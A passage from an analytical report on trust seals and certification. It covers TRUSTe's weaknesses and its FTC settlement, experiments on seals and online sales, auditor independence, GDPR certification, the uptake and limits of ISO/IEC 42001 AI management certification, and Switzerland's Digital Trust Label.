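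The second figure is evidence that certification had some effect, since even a small correction to a privacy policy may help someone. But TRUSTe did not describe the size of the changes, and adding one missing sentence to a policy would have counted. If every applicant can easily make the required change, the requirement does not separate good websites from bad ones, for the reason Spence gave.

TRUSTe also responded about the four websites that Edelman had criticised by name. It said that Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah had left the programme, and that FunWebProducts had never held the seal but had appeared on the membership list through a database error. Webhancer made tracking software that sometimes ended up on people's computers without their consent. It kept its certificate, though TRUSTe intended to make it submit its software to a new programme for downloads. In a comment under the post,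 Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, acknowledged that some companies were out of the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

TRUSTe also rarely acted against its members. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 and found that none had led TRUSTe to conclude that a member needed to change anything. According to its own fact sheet, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It pointed to its public expulsion of Gratis Internet, a company that the New York Attorney General later sued. But TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, according to a press report that Edelman cites. The Attorney General's case revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

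The post includes TRUSTe's statement that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Applicants would prefer that kind of error, but it is the more dangerous kind for someone deciding whether to hand over a credit card number. TRUSTe's terms and conditions also prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

The seal's narrow scope also caused trouble. A reader commenting on the post quoted an earlier TRUSTe chief executive, Bob Lewin, on a privacy controversy at RealNetworks, a maker of media software. Lewin had said that RealNetworks was a TRUSTe member but that the programme did not cover the problem, because the company's software rather than its website had collected the data. The reader asked where visitors could have learned of this limit.

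### The missed annual reviews

In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe stated in its published rules that it reviewed every certified company again each year to catch changes such as a new owner or a new use of personal data. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped this review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe, after becoming a for-profit company, kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still described TRUSTe as a non-profit.

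TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March, after a public comment period. The order prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status. According to a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the recertifications it carried out in those years.

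If that is right, TRUSTe did most of the work it had promised. But the payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, while a client could pay as much as $7,999 for a year's certification. Skipping a review saved TRUSTe money immediately, and nobody was likely to complain. The client kept its seal with less effort, and a visitor who clicked on the seal reached a page on TRUSTe's own website that gave the holder's name and the dates the seal was valid, but couldn't show that the review had been skipped.

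The FTC's case concerned TRUSTe's promises about its own work and did not establish that the websites in question had mistreated anyone's data. Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, compared sites with and without the TRUSTe seal among the 10,000 or so most visited websites, about 4% of which held it. The comparison used a general trust score, excluding the points awarded for the seal itself, and a public record of data breaches.

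Listokin found that TRUSTe's members were more likely than other websites to have a good trust score, but also more likely to have suffered a reported breach. Much of this reflected their popularity, and among the 500 most visited websites the differences had disappeared by 2015. Listokin then matched certified websites with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group had changed since 2007. Websites that gained the seal in that period became almost 5% less likely to have a good trust score, relative to their matches, and certified websites also had more breaches than the trend would predict. But the result for trust scores did not hold for websites that had been members throughout, and the available measures of privacy barely agreed with one another. The study weakly supports Edelman's claim that members were worse than other websites, but provides no evidence that the seal improved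 them.

### What a seal does for sales

The best evidence for seals comes from experiments on how shoppers respond to them. Özpolat and colleagues (2013), in *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing*, analysed 9,098 shopping sessions at one online retailer. A large seal provider ran the experiment, showing its seal to randomly chosen visitors. The retailer sold pharmaceuticals, according to the University of South Florida, where one of the researchers, Wolfgang Jank, worked. The university's *ISDS Professor Finds Trust Seals Help Business* reports that the seal increased the rate at which shoppers with items in their carts completed a purchase by about 84%, and revenue by about 113%.

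A larger experiment found much smaller effects. Özpolat (2011), in *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management*, studied 288,169 shopping carts from 493 online retailers in 2007. A seal provider again showed its seal to a random half of visitors. Shoppers completed 25.1% of carts when they could see the seal and 23.3% when they couldn't, which is about 7.5% more purchases from the same number of carts. After adjusting for product type, retailer size and other factors, Özpolat estimated that the seal raised the odds of a purchase (completed carts divided by abandoned ones) by 15.5% at a retailer of average size.

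Small retailers gained most. Özpolat's estimates imply that the seal raised the odds by about 32% at a shop with hardly any sales and made practically no difference at a shop with sales of $3.2 million over the period. This pattern fits the earlier finding on eBay's badge. New customers also responded more than returning ones. By Özpolat's estimates, shoppers ignored the seal once they had bought from the same retailer four times.

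Sales peaked when a retailer displayed one or two other seals beside the provider's own and fell when it displayed many. The published version of the research, *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015), reported that displaying more than two seals could reduce purchases. It also reported that the seal helped more with expensive carts, but only in the later stages of a purchase.

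The pharmacy result is probably a poor guide to other markets. Jank suggested that shoppers are more sensitive when they buy medicine, because more is at stake and an unknown online pharmacy is an unusually worrying place to spend money. The data also calls for some caution because it came from a seal company that had approached Jank, hoping for research that would persuade its clients that seals worked. Because customers were randomly assigned, the company couldn't steer promising ones towards the seal, but it could still choose which experiments to share.

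These seals may also have offered more than TRUSTe's did. The provider in the larger experiment checked each retailer's finances, identity and track record, and monitored its transactions afterwards. The company that approached Jank gave shoppers a money-back guarantee. Some shoppers may have responded to the guarantee, which, like Grossman's warranty, is useful even to someone who doubts the certifier's judgement.

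### How an inaccurate seal can still sell

The experiments measured whether shoppers respond to a seal, but could not have measured whether they are right to. The retailer was equally honest towards visitors who saw the seal and those who didn't. A dishonest retailer that ran the same experiment could have found the same increase in sales.

A dishonest shop might even have gained more from each extra customer than an honest one. If displaying a seal wins each shop two additional orders for every hundred carts, both earn the same margin on those orders, but the dishonest shop also sells the customers' email addresses. It therefore has more reason to apply for the seal, unless the certifier is likely to refuse it.

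Edelman offered two explanations for why shoppers hadn't learned to ignore TRUSTe's seal, after which nobody would pay for it. The first is that some shoppers learn slowly and judge a seal by the companies that held it years ago, so later members benefit from the good reputation of early ones. The second is that other shoppers never learn, and a certifier can stay in business if there are enough of them. Learning is especially hard with privacy, because a person who starts to receive 485 unwanted emails a week may not know which of a dozen websites passed on the address.

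Shoppers also have a poor understanding of what seals certify. QUT's *Trustmarks* summarises research in which people's recognition of such marks rose significantly over three years while their knowledge of them remained limited. In a 2000 survey by Portz and colleagues, more than half of consumers wrongly believed that the certifier approved of the company's business practices. *Do Trust Badges Work?*, from the marketing website TrustSignals, describes tests by Baymard in which shoppers picked the Norton seal as the most reassuring nearly 20 times as often as Thawte's or GeoTrust's. DigiCert owned all three brands and ran the same underlying checks for each, so the shoppers were evidently responding to a familiar name.

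Some people have become suspicious of seals altogether. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*, studied the causes and effects of this suspicion in an online experiment with 757 participants. People became more sceptical when they doubted that a seal matched the company's real quality, or that the certifier was honest, expert or independent. Sceptical participants tended to conclude that the company was trying to manipulate them. They trusted it less and felt less protected.

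Such doubts are reasonable. Lins and colleagues note that some websites copy the image of a seal they never earned, and that a certifier that depends on its clients' fees may hesitate to punish them. They also cite a survey in which some consumers reported trusting a website less when it displayed a seal. A careless certifier can therefore hurt honest applicants by letting dishonest firms share the badge and by making wary customers suspicious of anyone who carries it. But the experiment measured attitudes, whereas the sales experiments recorded purchases. The sceptics seem to have been too few in 2007 to outweigh the shoppers whom a seal reassured.

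### When the audited firm chooses the auditor

TRUSTe had the same incentives as any certifier paid by its applicants. Edelman observed that it earned a fee only if it certified a website. Clients also renewed, so turning one away could mean losing years of fees. A website that paid the top price for ten years was worth nearly $80,000 to TRUSTe. Expelling that website in the first year would have lost TRUSTe most of that money and only slightly improved its reputation, a benefit it would have shared with all its other members.

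Competition between certifiers can weaken audits further. Suppose Ardent asks two auditors for quotes. One wants to test whether the ranking software marks down older applicants, while the other will accept a written policy against age discrimination. Ardent hires the second, and its customers see a certificate with no sign that a stricter auditor was available. If enough firms do this, the stricter auditor must relax its demands or find other work.

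Making the certifier a non-profit doesn't remove the problem. TRUSTe was a non-profit throughout the period Edelman studied, but it still depended on its members' fees, and the FTC dates the first missed reviews to two years before it became a for-profit company. Stahl and Strausz defend certification paid for by sellers on the grounds that buyers can learn something from a missing certificate, but that is little help if the certificates that do exist are wrong.

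Accreditation is supposed to restrain lenient auditors, and a certifier that expects to stay in business for a long time has a reputation to protect. It is hard to tell how well these restraints work, because outsiders rarely know what an auditor should have found. Air pollution is one of the few subjects where someone can check an auditor's findings by measuring again.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared environmental auditors' reports with independent measurements. The state required certain industrial plants to be audited, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59% did. The auditors'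 readings tended to fall just below the limit.

The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose roughly half of them for a new system. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, so a plant could no longer look for a lenient one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund instead of a payment from the plant. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

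Under this system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limits. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest reduction relative to how much plants differ from one another. They did so even though the legal limits hadn't changed and the only new pressure on them came from more honest reports.

This is unusually strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and who checks their work. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Paying auditors from a common fund might achieve little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements alone might have been enough.

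The same remedy would be hard to apply to a voluntary AI label. The plants in Gujarat couldn't avoid an audit, and a regulator read the results. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how that regulator also approved the changes and took part in the study team. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can decline certification or move to a rival scheme that lets it choose. An auditor who was too generous is also harder to catch, because a second engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney and compare the number with the first, but no such simple measurement shows whether a company manages its AI responsibly.

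### Certificates under European data protection law

The European Union tried to give privacy certification a firmer legal basis in its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Article 42 encourages voluntary certification of how organisations handle personal data. A data protection authority or an accredited certifier issues each certificate for at most three years and must withdraw it if the holder stops meeting the requirements. The authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, must first approve the criteria. A certifier therefore can't do what TRUSTe did at first, which was to accept any privacy policy.

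The safeguards delayed certification. Companies had nowhere to apply for an Article 42 certificate until 2022, four years after the regulation took effect, when Luxembourg adopted the first national scheme. The Board approved Europrivacy, the first seal for the whole Union, in October of that year.

The legal reward for applying is also small. Under Article 42, a certificate does not reduce a company's responsibility for complying with the law, and the authorities can investigate a certified company as freely as any other. If they fine the company, they must take the certificate into account, but the regulation doesn't promise a lower fine. A certificate can also help justify sending personal data outside the Union, although companies have other ways to do that, such as standard contract clauses.

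Certification covers particular operations, such as a payroll service or a customer database, so a large company might need several certificates. A certificate for an organisation's management system does not qualify, because the regulation requires certifiers to be accredited under the standard for certifying products, processes and services. A supplier whose customers already ask for a general information-security certificate would have to pay for a second audit to get a privacy certificate those customers may never have heard of.

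## ISO/IEC 42001: what it certifies and who has bought it

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, avoids one of the difficulties that have held back Europe's privacy certificates. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, can add the AI certificate without starting again, because the two standards have the same structure. Both, like the quality standard ISO 9001, require a policy, people in charge, internal audits and a process for correcting mistakes.

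### What a company has to do

A company can apply whether it develops AI, supplies it to others or only uses it. According to Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, the standard adds to the common plan by requiring the company to assess and treat the risks of its AI systems, manage the data they depend on and carry out impact assessments. An impact assessment covers how a system could affect people, including those who are not customers.

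If Ardent puts its ranking software under the standard, it must consider whether the software treats people with gaps in their employment unfairly, decide what to do about any unfairness, put someone in charge and check later that this person did the work. The standard sets no limit on unfair rejections, so Ardent chooses its own target, and the auditors check that the company has a sensible way of pursuing that target.

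An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, which are specific measures such as recording where training data came from or giving outsiders a way to report harm. In a document called the Statement of Applicability, the company records which controls it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. According to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), auditors work through this document in a certification audit.

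Two companies whose certificates look the same may have adopted quite different controls. JSA's *JIS Q42006*, a draft Japanese standard for certifiers with the same technical content as ISO/IEC 42006, mentions the case of a company with no controls for developing AI systems. That is reasonable if the company only uses software it has bought, but less so if it writes its own. The certificate gives the version number of the Statement but not its contents, so a customer who wants to know what the company left out has to ask for the Statement.

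### How the audit runs

The certifier audits a new applicant in two stages. In the first, the auditors read the documents describing the management system, study how the company assessed its risks and judge whether it is ready for the next stage. In the second, they check whether the system works in practice and whether staff follow the company's own policies and procedures.

If Ardent's policy requires a manager to approve every change to the ranking software, the auditors will read that policy at the first stage. At the second stage, they might pick ten recent changes and check that a manager approved each one. If three approvals were missing, the auditors would record a nonconformity, and Ardent would have to correct the cause. If none were missing, the auditors would know that managers had approved the changes, but not whether the changes made the software fairer.

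Auditors may also have to work without the most revealing material. Under the rules for certifiers, a client can declare before the audit that its source code, raw data or other sensitive records are off limits. The certifier must decide whether it can audit properly without them, and may not begin if it can't.

A certificate lasts at most three years. The certifier returns for surveillance audits, which should take about a third as much time each year as the original audit. A full renewal should take at least two thirds as much time as the original. If the company's AI has high-risk uses, such as in health care, the certifier and the company must also agree on extra surveillance, which can include setting warning signs that would trigger another audit.

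The rules set a starting figure for the length of the first audit, based on how many people in the company work on AI systems and whether the company develops AI or only uses it.

| People working on AI | Auditor-days, developer | Auditor-days, user |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 | 18.5 |

Certifiers then add time for complications. In one worked example in the rules, a company with 10,500 employees in Australia and Spain uses an AI system to track everyone's working hours and efficiency. The certifier counts 427 people as involved with the system, which gives a basic allowance of 11 days, and adds one day for the second country's regulations. It adds no time for staff monitoring because the basic allowance already includes one sensitive use.

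Certifiers usually quote their prices privately, but these figures allow a rough estimate. A developer with 125 people working on AI needs 12 auditor-days in the first year and about four in each of the next two. At an assumed £1,500 a day, the audits would cost £30,000 over three years. The developer also has to pay for its own staff's time and perhaps for a consultant. The consultant can't be its certifier, because certifiers are not allowed to advise clients they certify on AI, security, data protection or risk management.

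A developer with ten employees needs half an auditor-day per employee, about 190 times as much as a developer with 10,700 employees. The audit is a trivial expense for a large software vendor, but it may cost a startup as much as employing someone for several months.

### Reading the certificates

Auditdata (2026), a software company in Copenhagen, has published its one-page ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, and the certifier decided a week later to grant the certificate. It is valid until April 2029 if the company passes its surveillance audits, the first of which is due by April 2027.

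The scope of Auditdata's certificate is the "use of Artificial Intelligence" to support developing, operating and improving the company's products, to provide consulting services and to run its internal processes. It doesn't name any AI system. A customer can infer that the certifier looked at how Auditdata's staff use AI, but not whether it examined any particular AI feature in a product. The details are in version 2 of the Statement of Applicability, which isn't part of the certificate.

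Auditdata's certificate also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". The rules for certifiers require every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to carry such a statement, because the audit covers the organisation, not its products. The company may announce that it has a certified management system, but it may not put a badge on its software that implies an auditor approved the software.

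Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is a far larger business, and its certificate has a more specific scope. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that the first certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several companies; Q Business, an assistant for office workers; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not cover Rekognition, the AWS service that can compare faces. The auditors returned a year later and reported no findings.

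AWS customers can therefore check whether the certificate covers the service they use, which Auditdata customers cannot do. But the Bedrock certificate concerns how AWS manages the service, and many of the models on it come from other developers. A bank that builds a chatbot on Bedrock still has to find out how the model behaves and decide whether it is safe for that use.

Some scopes are narrower still. TÜV Rheinland (2025) certified the Japanese technology group NTT DATA for developing and providing a single generative AI product. The certifiers' rules offer some protection against misleading scopes by requiring a scope to include all the important processes and risks connected with the AI systems it covers, and requiring the company to take account of the scope's links to anything outside it. These rules would stop Ardent from certifying only the harmless half of its ranking software,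 but probably not from certifying only its support chatbot, because a chatbot is a separate system with its own risks.

### How many companies hold one

The ISO Survey, an annual count of management-system certificates, first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, whose results came out in autumn 2026. It counts only certificates from accredited certifiers that were valid on 31 December 2025. Global ACI, the successor to the International Accreditation Forum, describes the results in an announcement titled *ISO Survey 2025*. The announcement gives totals for the three most common standards, but for ISO/IEC 42001 it doesn't give the number of certificates or sites, or the leading countries.

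The only figure to compare them with is much weaker. NovelVista, a training company, puts the number of holders at about 350 by mid-2026, based on industry compilations it doesn't name. The compilers probably rely on press releases and so miss companies that didn't issue one.

| Standard | Subject | Certificates | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,611,729 | End of 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 | End of 2024 |
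| ISO 45001 | Safety at work | 38,654 | End of 2019, 21 months after publication |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI | About 350 (unofficial) | Mid-2026, 30 months after publication |

Even if the unofficial count missed nine holders out of ten, there would be only about 3,500, or one AI certificate for every 28 in information security. ISO 9001 is far ahead, as expected of a standard that dates from 1987. The early figures for ISO 45001, from DQS's *EVOLUCIÓN DE LAS CERTIFICACIONES ISO EN EL MUNDO Y EN ESPAÑA* (2022), make a fairer comparison by age, but that standard had advantages too. It replaced an older one whose holders needed to switch, and nearly every large employer has to think about accidents at work.

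The survey's growth rates can also mislead. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, the source of the information-security figure, shows certificates more than doubling in a year, from 47,291. Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026) notes that the survey had meanwhile switched from certifiers' voluntary returns to the accreditation bodies' database, so some of the new certificates had presumably existed before but not been counted.

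Many more organisations are interested in the AI standard than are certified to it. In research by BSI, the British certifier, 26% of organisations said they were taking steps to align with it. BSI sells the audits, and "taking steps" could mean as little as buying a copy of the standard. If a small fraction of those organisations had hired an auditor, there would be tens of thousands of certificates. Most of them seem to want the guidance without the certificate, or at least not to have found a reason to pay for one yet.

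### Who buys it, and why

Known holders include AWS and Anthropic, which other businesses depend on for AI. AWS was the first large cloud provider to announce a certificate. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and calls it the first, although AWS had announced its own two months earlier.

These companies sell to cautious corporate customers, and CEPA argues that the certificate gives them evidence that an outsider has looked at how the supplier manages AI. A purchasing department can't test a large AI model thoroughly, but it can ask for a certificate. In many contracts, large customers already require a security credential, either ISO/IEC 27001 certification or a SOC 2 report, an American equivalent, and they can ask for the AI certificate in the same supplier questionnaire.

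The certifiers' rules give large suppliers another reason to get certified first. Under one of the two suggested methods for calculating audit time, having certified suppliers counts towards a shorter audit. An insurer that builds its claims software on a certified cloud service may therefore need fewer auditor-days for its own certificate. This makes certification slightly cheaper for the cloud provider's customers, and the provider has more reason to hold a certificate as more of them apply. The effect makes firms and customers less likely to wait for each other to move, but only among companies that already want the certificate.

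The best-supported explanation for why many of the smaller buyers got certified is that it cost them little extra. IQ-EQ (2025), a financial services group, already held certificates for information security and IT services when it added the AI certificate. The Datatech Times' *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that a Singapore app developer obtained the certificate alongside renewed security and privacy certificates, all from the German certifier TÜV SÜD. The rules allow a certifier to combine these audits and accept shared documents, provided the AI audit is no less thorough. But the rules also treat the calculated auditor-days as a minimum, so most of the saving probably comes from the company's own preparation.

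This saving makes the certificate less informative in one respect. In Spence's model, a signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if the good ones can get it more easily. A company practised at passing security audits will find ISO/IEC 42001 easier than a newcomer will, even if the newcomer's AI is safer, so the certificate may partly reflect experience with certification.

Publicity is an evident motive for certification. KPMG International (2025) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting networks' international entities to be certified. The claim was limited to international entities because KPMG firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already had certificates. Integral Ad Science, which measures online advertising, combined ISO/IEC 42001 with two other AI seals and announced that no other company in the world held all three, according to MarTech Series.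 One of the other two seals came from TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe.

Publicity may not be enough to make these companies renew, because they benefit from being first only once. AWS's original certificate expires by about November 2027, and many others will expire in 2028. If holders let their certificates lapse, that will suggest that customers weren't asking for them.

Consultancies have another reason to get certified. KPMG Canada (2026) said that going through certification had given it practical experience to share with clients facing the same questions. A consultancy that sells help with ISO/IEC 42001 practically needs the certificate itself, but this demand depends on other companies wanting the certificate for their own reasons.

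Some companies may find the standard useful in itself. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given it structure for managing AI risks, security and privacy. A fast-growing company can benefit from having to write down who is responsible for what, even if no customer ever looks at the certificate. But a company could follow the standard without paying for an audit, so this benefit explains why companies adopt the standard better than it explains why they get certified.

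Nobody seems to have measured whether the certificate wins contracts. There is no equivalent of the experiments in which a seal provider showed its seal to half of an online shop's visitors, and one would be difficult to run because a company can't easily hide its certification from a random half of its corporate customers. A vendor could still compare its success in tenders before and after certification, or publish how often buyers asked for the certificate in tenders. Until someone does, the evidence that corporate buyers are driving demand is mostly the word of companies that hold or sell certificates.

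### Nineteen months without a rulebook

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and certifiers began to sell certificates for it. The rules for auditing it, ISO/IEC 42006, did not come out until July 2025. Tesseract Academy points out that for about nineteen months, certifiers worked under the general rules for management systems, which are not specific to AI. AWS and Anthropic received their first certificates during this period.

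Accreditation bodies had started without the new rules as well, as the dates in the certifiers' announcements show.

- September 2024: ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited the certifier Schellman.
- December 2024: the Dutch accreditation body accredited BSI.
- November 2025: BSI announced its British accreditation, from UKAS.
- March 2026: BSI (2026) announced that ANAB had accredited it too.

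BSI had its British accreditation by 25 November 2025, when ITWeb carried its announcement, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). Tesseract Academy dates the original announcement to 17 November. CEPA's date of January 2026 for the accreditation is therefore too late.

A certificate issued before the new rules may still be sound. Schellman and BSI had years of experience with other management systems, and their accreditation bodies had checked them against the general rules. The problem also shrinks with time, because certificates last at most three years. All the early ones will have expired by July 2028, and surveillance audits come sooner.

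The new rules are not very demanding about auditors' knowledge of AI. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. The leader of an audit team should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years from 2026, three information-security audits are enough. A new field needs an exception like this because nobody has the required experience at first. But it means that, for now, someone who has mostly audited information security can lead the audit of a company that develops large AI models.

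Accreditation bodies also do not yet fully recognise one another's work on this standard. Japan AISI reports that bodies in the Asia-Pacific region agreed in 2024 to include it in their mutual recognition agreement once the rules for certifiers existed. Worldwide recognition was still under discussion in October 2025. A customer in Tokyo who receives a certificate from an American certifier may therefore have less formal assurance that it is equivalent to a local one than they would with an ISO 9001 certificate.

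### Checking that a certificate exists

Customers also have trouble looking up who is certified. The international database lets a user confirm a certificate, but Tesseract Academy found that it doesn't list certificates by certifier. If a search finds nothing, the supplier may not be certified, or the user may just lack the right details.

Checking the certifier can also be difficult. Tesseract Academy searched more than 9,000 records in UKAS's public register in 2026 and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI's announcement. This looks like a fault in the register rather than in the accreditation, but it still leaves customers relying on the certifier's word while BSI itself speaks of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers.

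A determined customer can overcome most of these problems by asking the supplier for the certificate number, the certifier's name, the date the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and the Statement of Applicability. Auditdata's certificate includes a code for checking its validity with the certifier. Tesseract Academy, which recommends asking such questions, sells audits of suppliers' claims, but its advice is sound. A supplier with a proper certificate should be able to answer within a day. A jobseeker rejected by Ardent's software has no comparable way to ask for this information.

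### Why the standard leaves out the model's behaviour

The most serious objection is that a company can pass the audit with an AI system that behaves badly. Ardent can assess the risk of age discrimination, set a weak target, miss it, record the failure, plan an improvement and still pass. A good auditor might call the target inadequate, but the standard contains no figure to support that judgement.

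Defenders can reply that a test result goes out of date faster than a process does. A company may change its model every few weeks, and a certificate for an old version would be no use to current customers. An organisation that tests each new version, watches for complaints and fixes what it finds gives some protection against problems that no auditor has yet thought of. The certifiers' rules also require an audit team to be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people to the part of the management system that should have prevented it.

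This is a good argument for auditing processes, but not for auditing them alone. Makers of many physical products face both kinds of check. Japan AISI notes that Japan's product mark and the European CE mark can involve assessing the factory's management as well as the product. The rules for certifiers allow a product scheme to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating the audit. A white paper from Microsoft and the accounting firm EY proposed something similar for privacy, with auditors assessing the management system in the usual way and the detailed controls under the rules for certifying products. Japan AISI says the idea has since influenced ISO's work on AI. For now, customers who rely on ISO/IEC 42001 when buying get an audit of the supplier's management system but not of the product.

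### What European law does to demand

Many companies first looked at the standard with the deadline for the European Union's AI Act in mind. The Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI, which includes recruitment software like Ardent's and some medical and credit-scoring systems. Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed some of the most demanding high-risk duties until 2027 and 2028.

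The delay could raise or lower demand for the certificate. Companies that wanted it as practice for the Act now have less reason to hurry, and this effect should be strongest among those with high-risk products. But customers still want reassurance, and CEPA argues that companies are turning to ISO standards because governments haven't yet supplied clear rules. That demand should be strongest among general suppliers such as cloud providers, because a date in 2027 changes little about what their customers ask today.

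In July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a quality-management standard for providers of high-risk AI that competes with ISO/IEC 42001. Once the European Commission formally recognises the new standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the EU AI Act, and an authority that disagrees would have to show why. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption. It is a general standard for managing AI, and Japan AISI describes certification to it as a voluntary activity rather than a way of complying with regulation.

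If Ardent sells in Europe and can afford only one of the two, it should choose the European standard, because the law gives it a value that doesn't depend on whether employers have heard of it. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, since the ISO certificate is known worldwide, and notes that large companies can manage the duplication but small vendors may struggle. Certifiers are preparing for companies to buy both, and BSI is seeking the right to assess products under the AI Act so that it can sell the two services together. The European standard offers little to the many companies whose AI isn't high-risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 has few competitors for their business.

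### The demand it has found

Uptake of ISO/IEC 42001 has been strong among the companies that matter most and modest elsewhere. Several of the largest AI developers and cloud providers hold certificates less than three years after the standard was published. But more than a quarter of the organisations BSI asked say they are aligning with the standard, and by comparison a few hundred certificate holders, or even a few thousand, would be a small number.

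The evidence of customer demand is weaker but not negligible. Suppliers such as AWS let customers download the certificate, which suggests that some customers want it. For a company that already has an information-security certificate, the extra cost is low enough that a few questions from important customers could justify it. If a company has hundreds of millions in sales, a certificate that costs £30,000 over three years is worth buying even if it rescues only one contract. Uptake is therefore a poor measure of how much customers care.

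It is unknown whether certification has made the public any safer. Nobody appears to have studied whether certified companies have fewer serious incidents than similar uncertified ones, or whether their products improved after the first audit. The standard could do some good by making companies think about the people their systems affect before a customer or a court makes them do so. But those people can't see the Statement of Applicability, don't know which systems it covers, and will seldom learn that the certificate exists, because it isn't allowed to appear as a label on a product.

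## AI labels for consumers and ethics-minded buyers

Purchasing departments are the main audience for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Other schemes are aimed at users of digital services, or at buyers who prefer responsible companies, and let holders display a mark where those people will see it. These schemes are a more direct test of whether anyone will pay for a sign of trustworthiness.

### A Swiss label for digital services

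The Swiss Digital Initiative, a Geneva foundation, began work on the Digital Trust Label in 2020. The foundation's president, Doris Leuthard, called the label a "fair-trade label for the digital age" when SGS took it over in 2025. An auditor checks one service, such as a banking app, against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* compares the label to an organic-food label combined with a nutrition table, because it shows that the service meets the mandatory criteria and users can also read about each of the four areas.

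digitalswitzerland, the association that started the foundation, put the price at 22,000 to 45,000 Swiss francs for three years, including two checks during that time. SGS now quotes a price for each service, according to SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification*. At the top of the earlier range, a company pays 15,000 francs a year, not counting its own staff's time. If it earns 30 francs a year from each customer, the label must bring in 500 extra customers to pay for itself. That is growth of 0.05% for a service with a million users, but 10% for a service with 5,000.

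The reinsurer Swiss Re and the telephone company Swisscom held the Digital Trust Label at its launch in January 2022. Swiss Digital Initiative's *Launch of the Digital Trust Label* reported that Credit Suisse was being audited and that seven more companies had registered. Swiss Re, Swisscom and Credit Suisse had all helped to test the criteria, so their early applications are weak evidence of wider demand. In May, Zahn (2022), in *WEF 2022*, counted five holders and fourteen more companies committed to getting the label that year. Later announcements name some holders but give no total. Progress seems to have been slower than the foundation expected. UBS had registered by January 2022, but Daily Excelsior's *Swiss foundation offers trust label amid growing digital embrace* still listed it in March 2023 among organisations planning to get the label that year.

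Most of the named holders were already well known in Switzerland, and such companies need a label least and can most easily afford one. PeopleWeek, a personnel software maker that also holds the label, probably needs it more and can less easily afford it. A general mark of trust can also mislead. Two weeks after the Daily Excelsior article, UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse, which was failing. The label covered only a digital service, not the bank's finances, but the word "trust" on a bank's app could suggest both.

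David Atienza, a scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, told Daily Excelsior that the label was expensive and that repeating the certification after every software update would be difficult. An app that changes every two weeks goes through about 78 versions in three years but gets only two checks after the original audit. Atienza wanted a government or an international body to offer the label instead, with some legal backing.

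The foundation handed the label to SGS, an auditing company. Previously, outside auditors wrote a report, and the foundation's own committee reviewed it before awarding the label. SGS now owns the scheme and sells the audits, which gives it more reason to be lenient with applicants than the foundation had, although a panel of experts still reviews the findings. But SGS has nearly 100,000 employees and a worldwide testing business, so a scandal could cost it far more than the label is likely to earn.

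Swiss companies do adopt some labels. More than 1,500 use one of the marks run by swiss made software, whose *2025 annual review* reports that almost 200 joined in 2025. These marks identify software and digital services as Swiss, which is easier to explain than trustworthiness and presumably easier to establish. The organisation links their growth to political uncertainty and concern about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Many customers evidently already wanted a Swiss supplier, and the mark helps them find one.

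### A cheaper seal in Denmark

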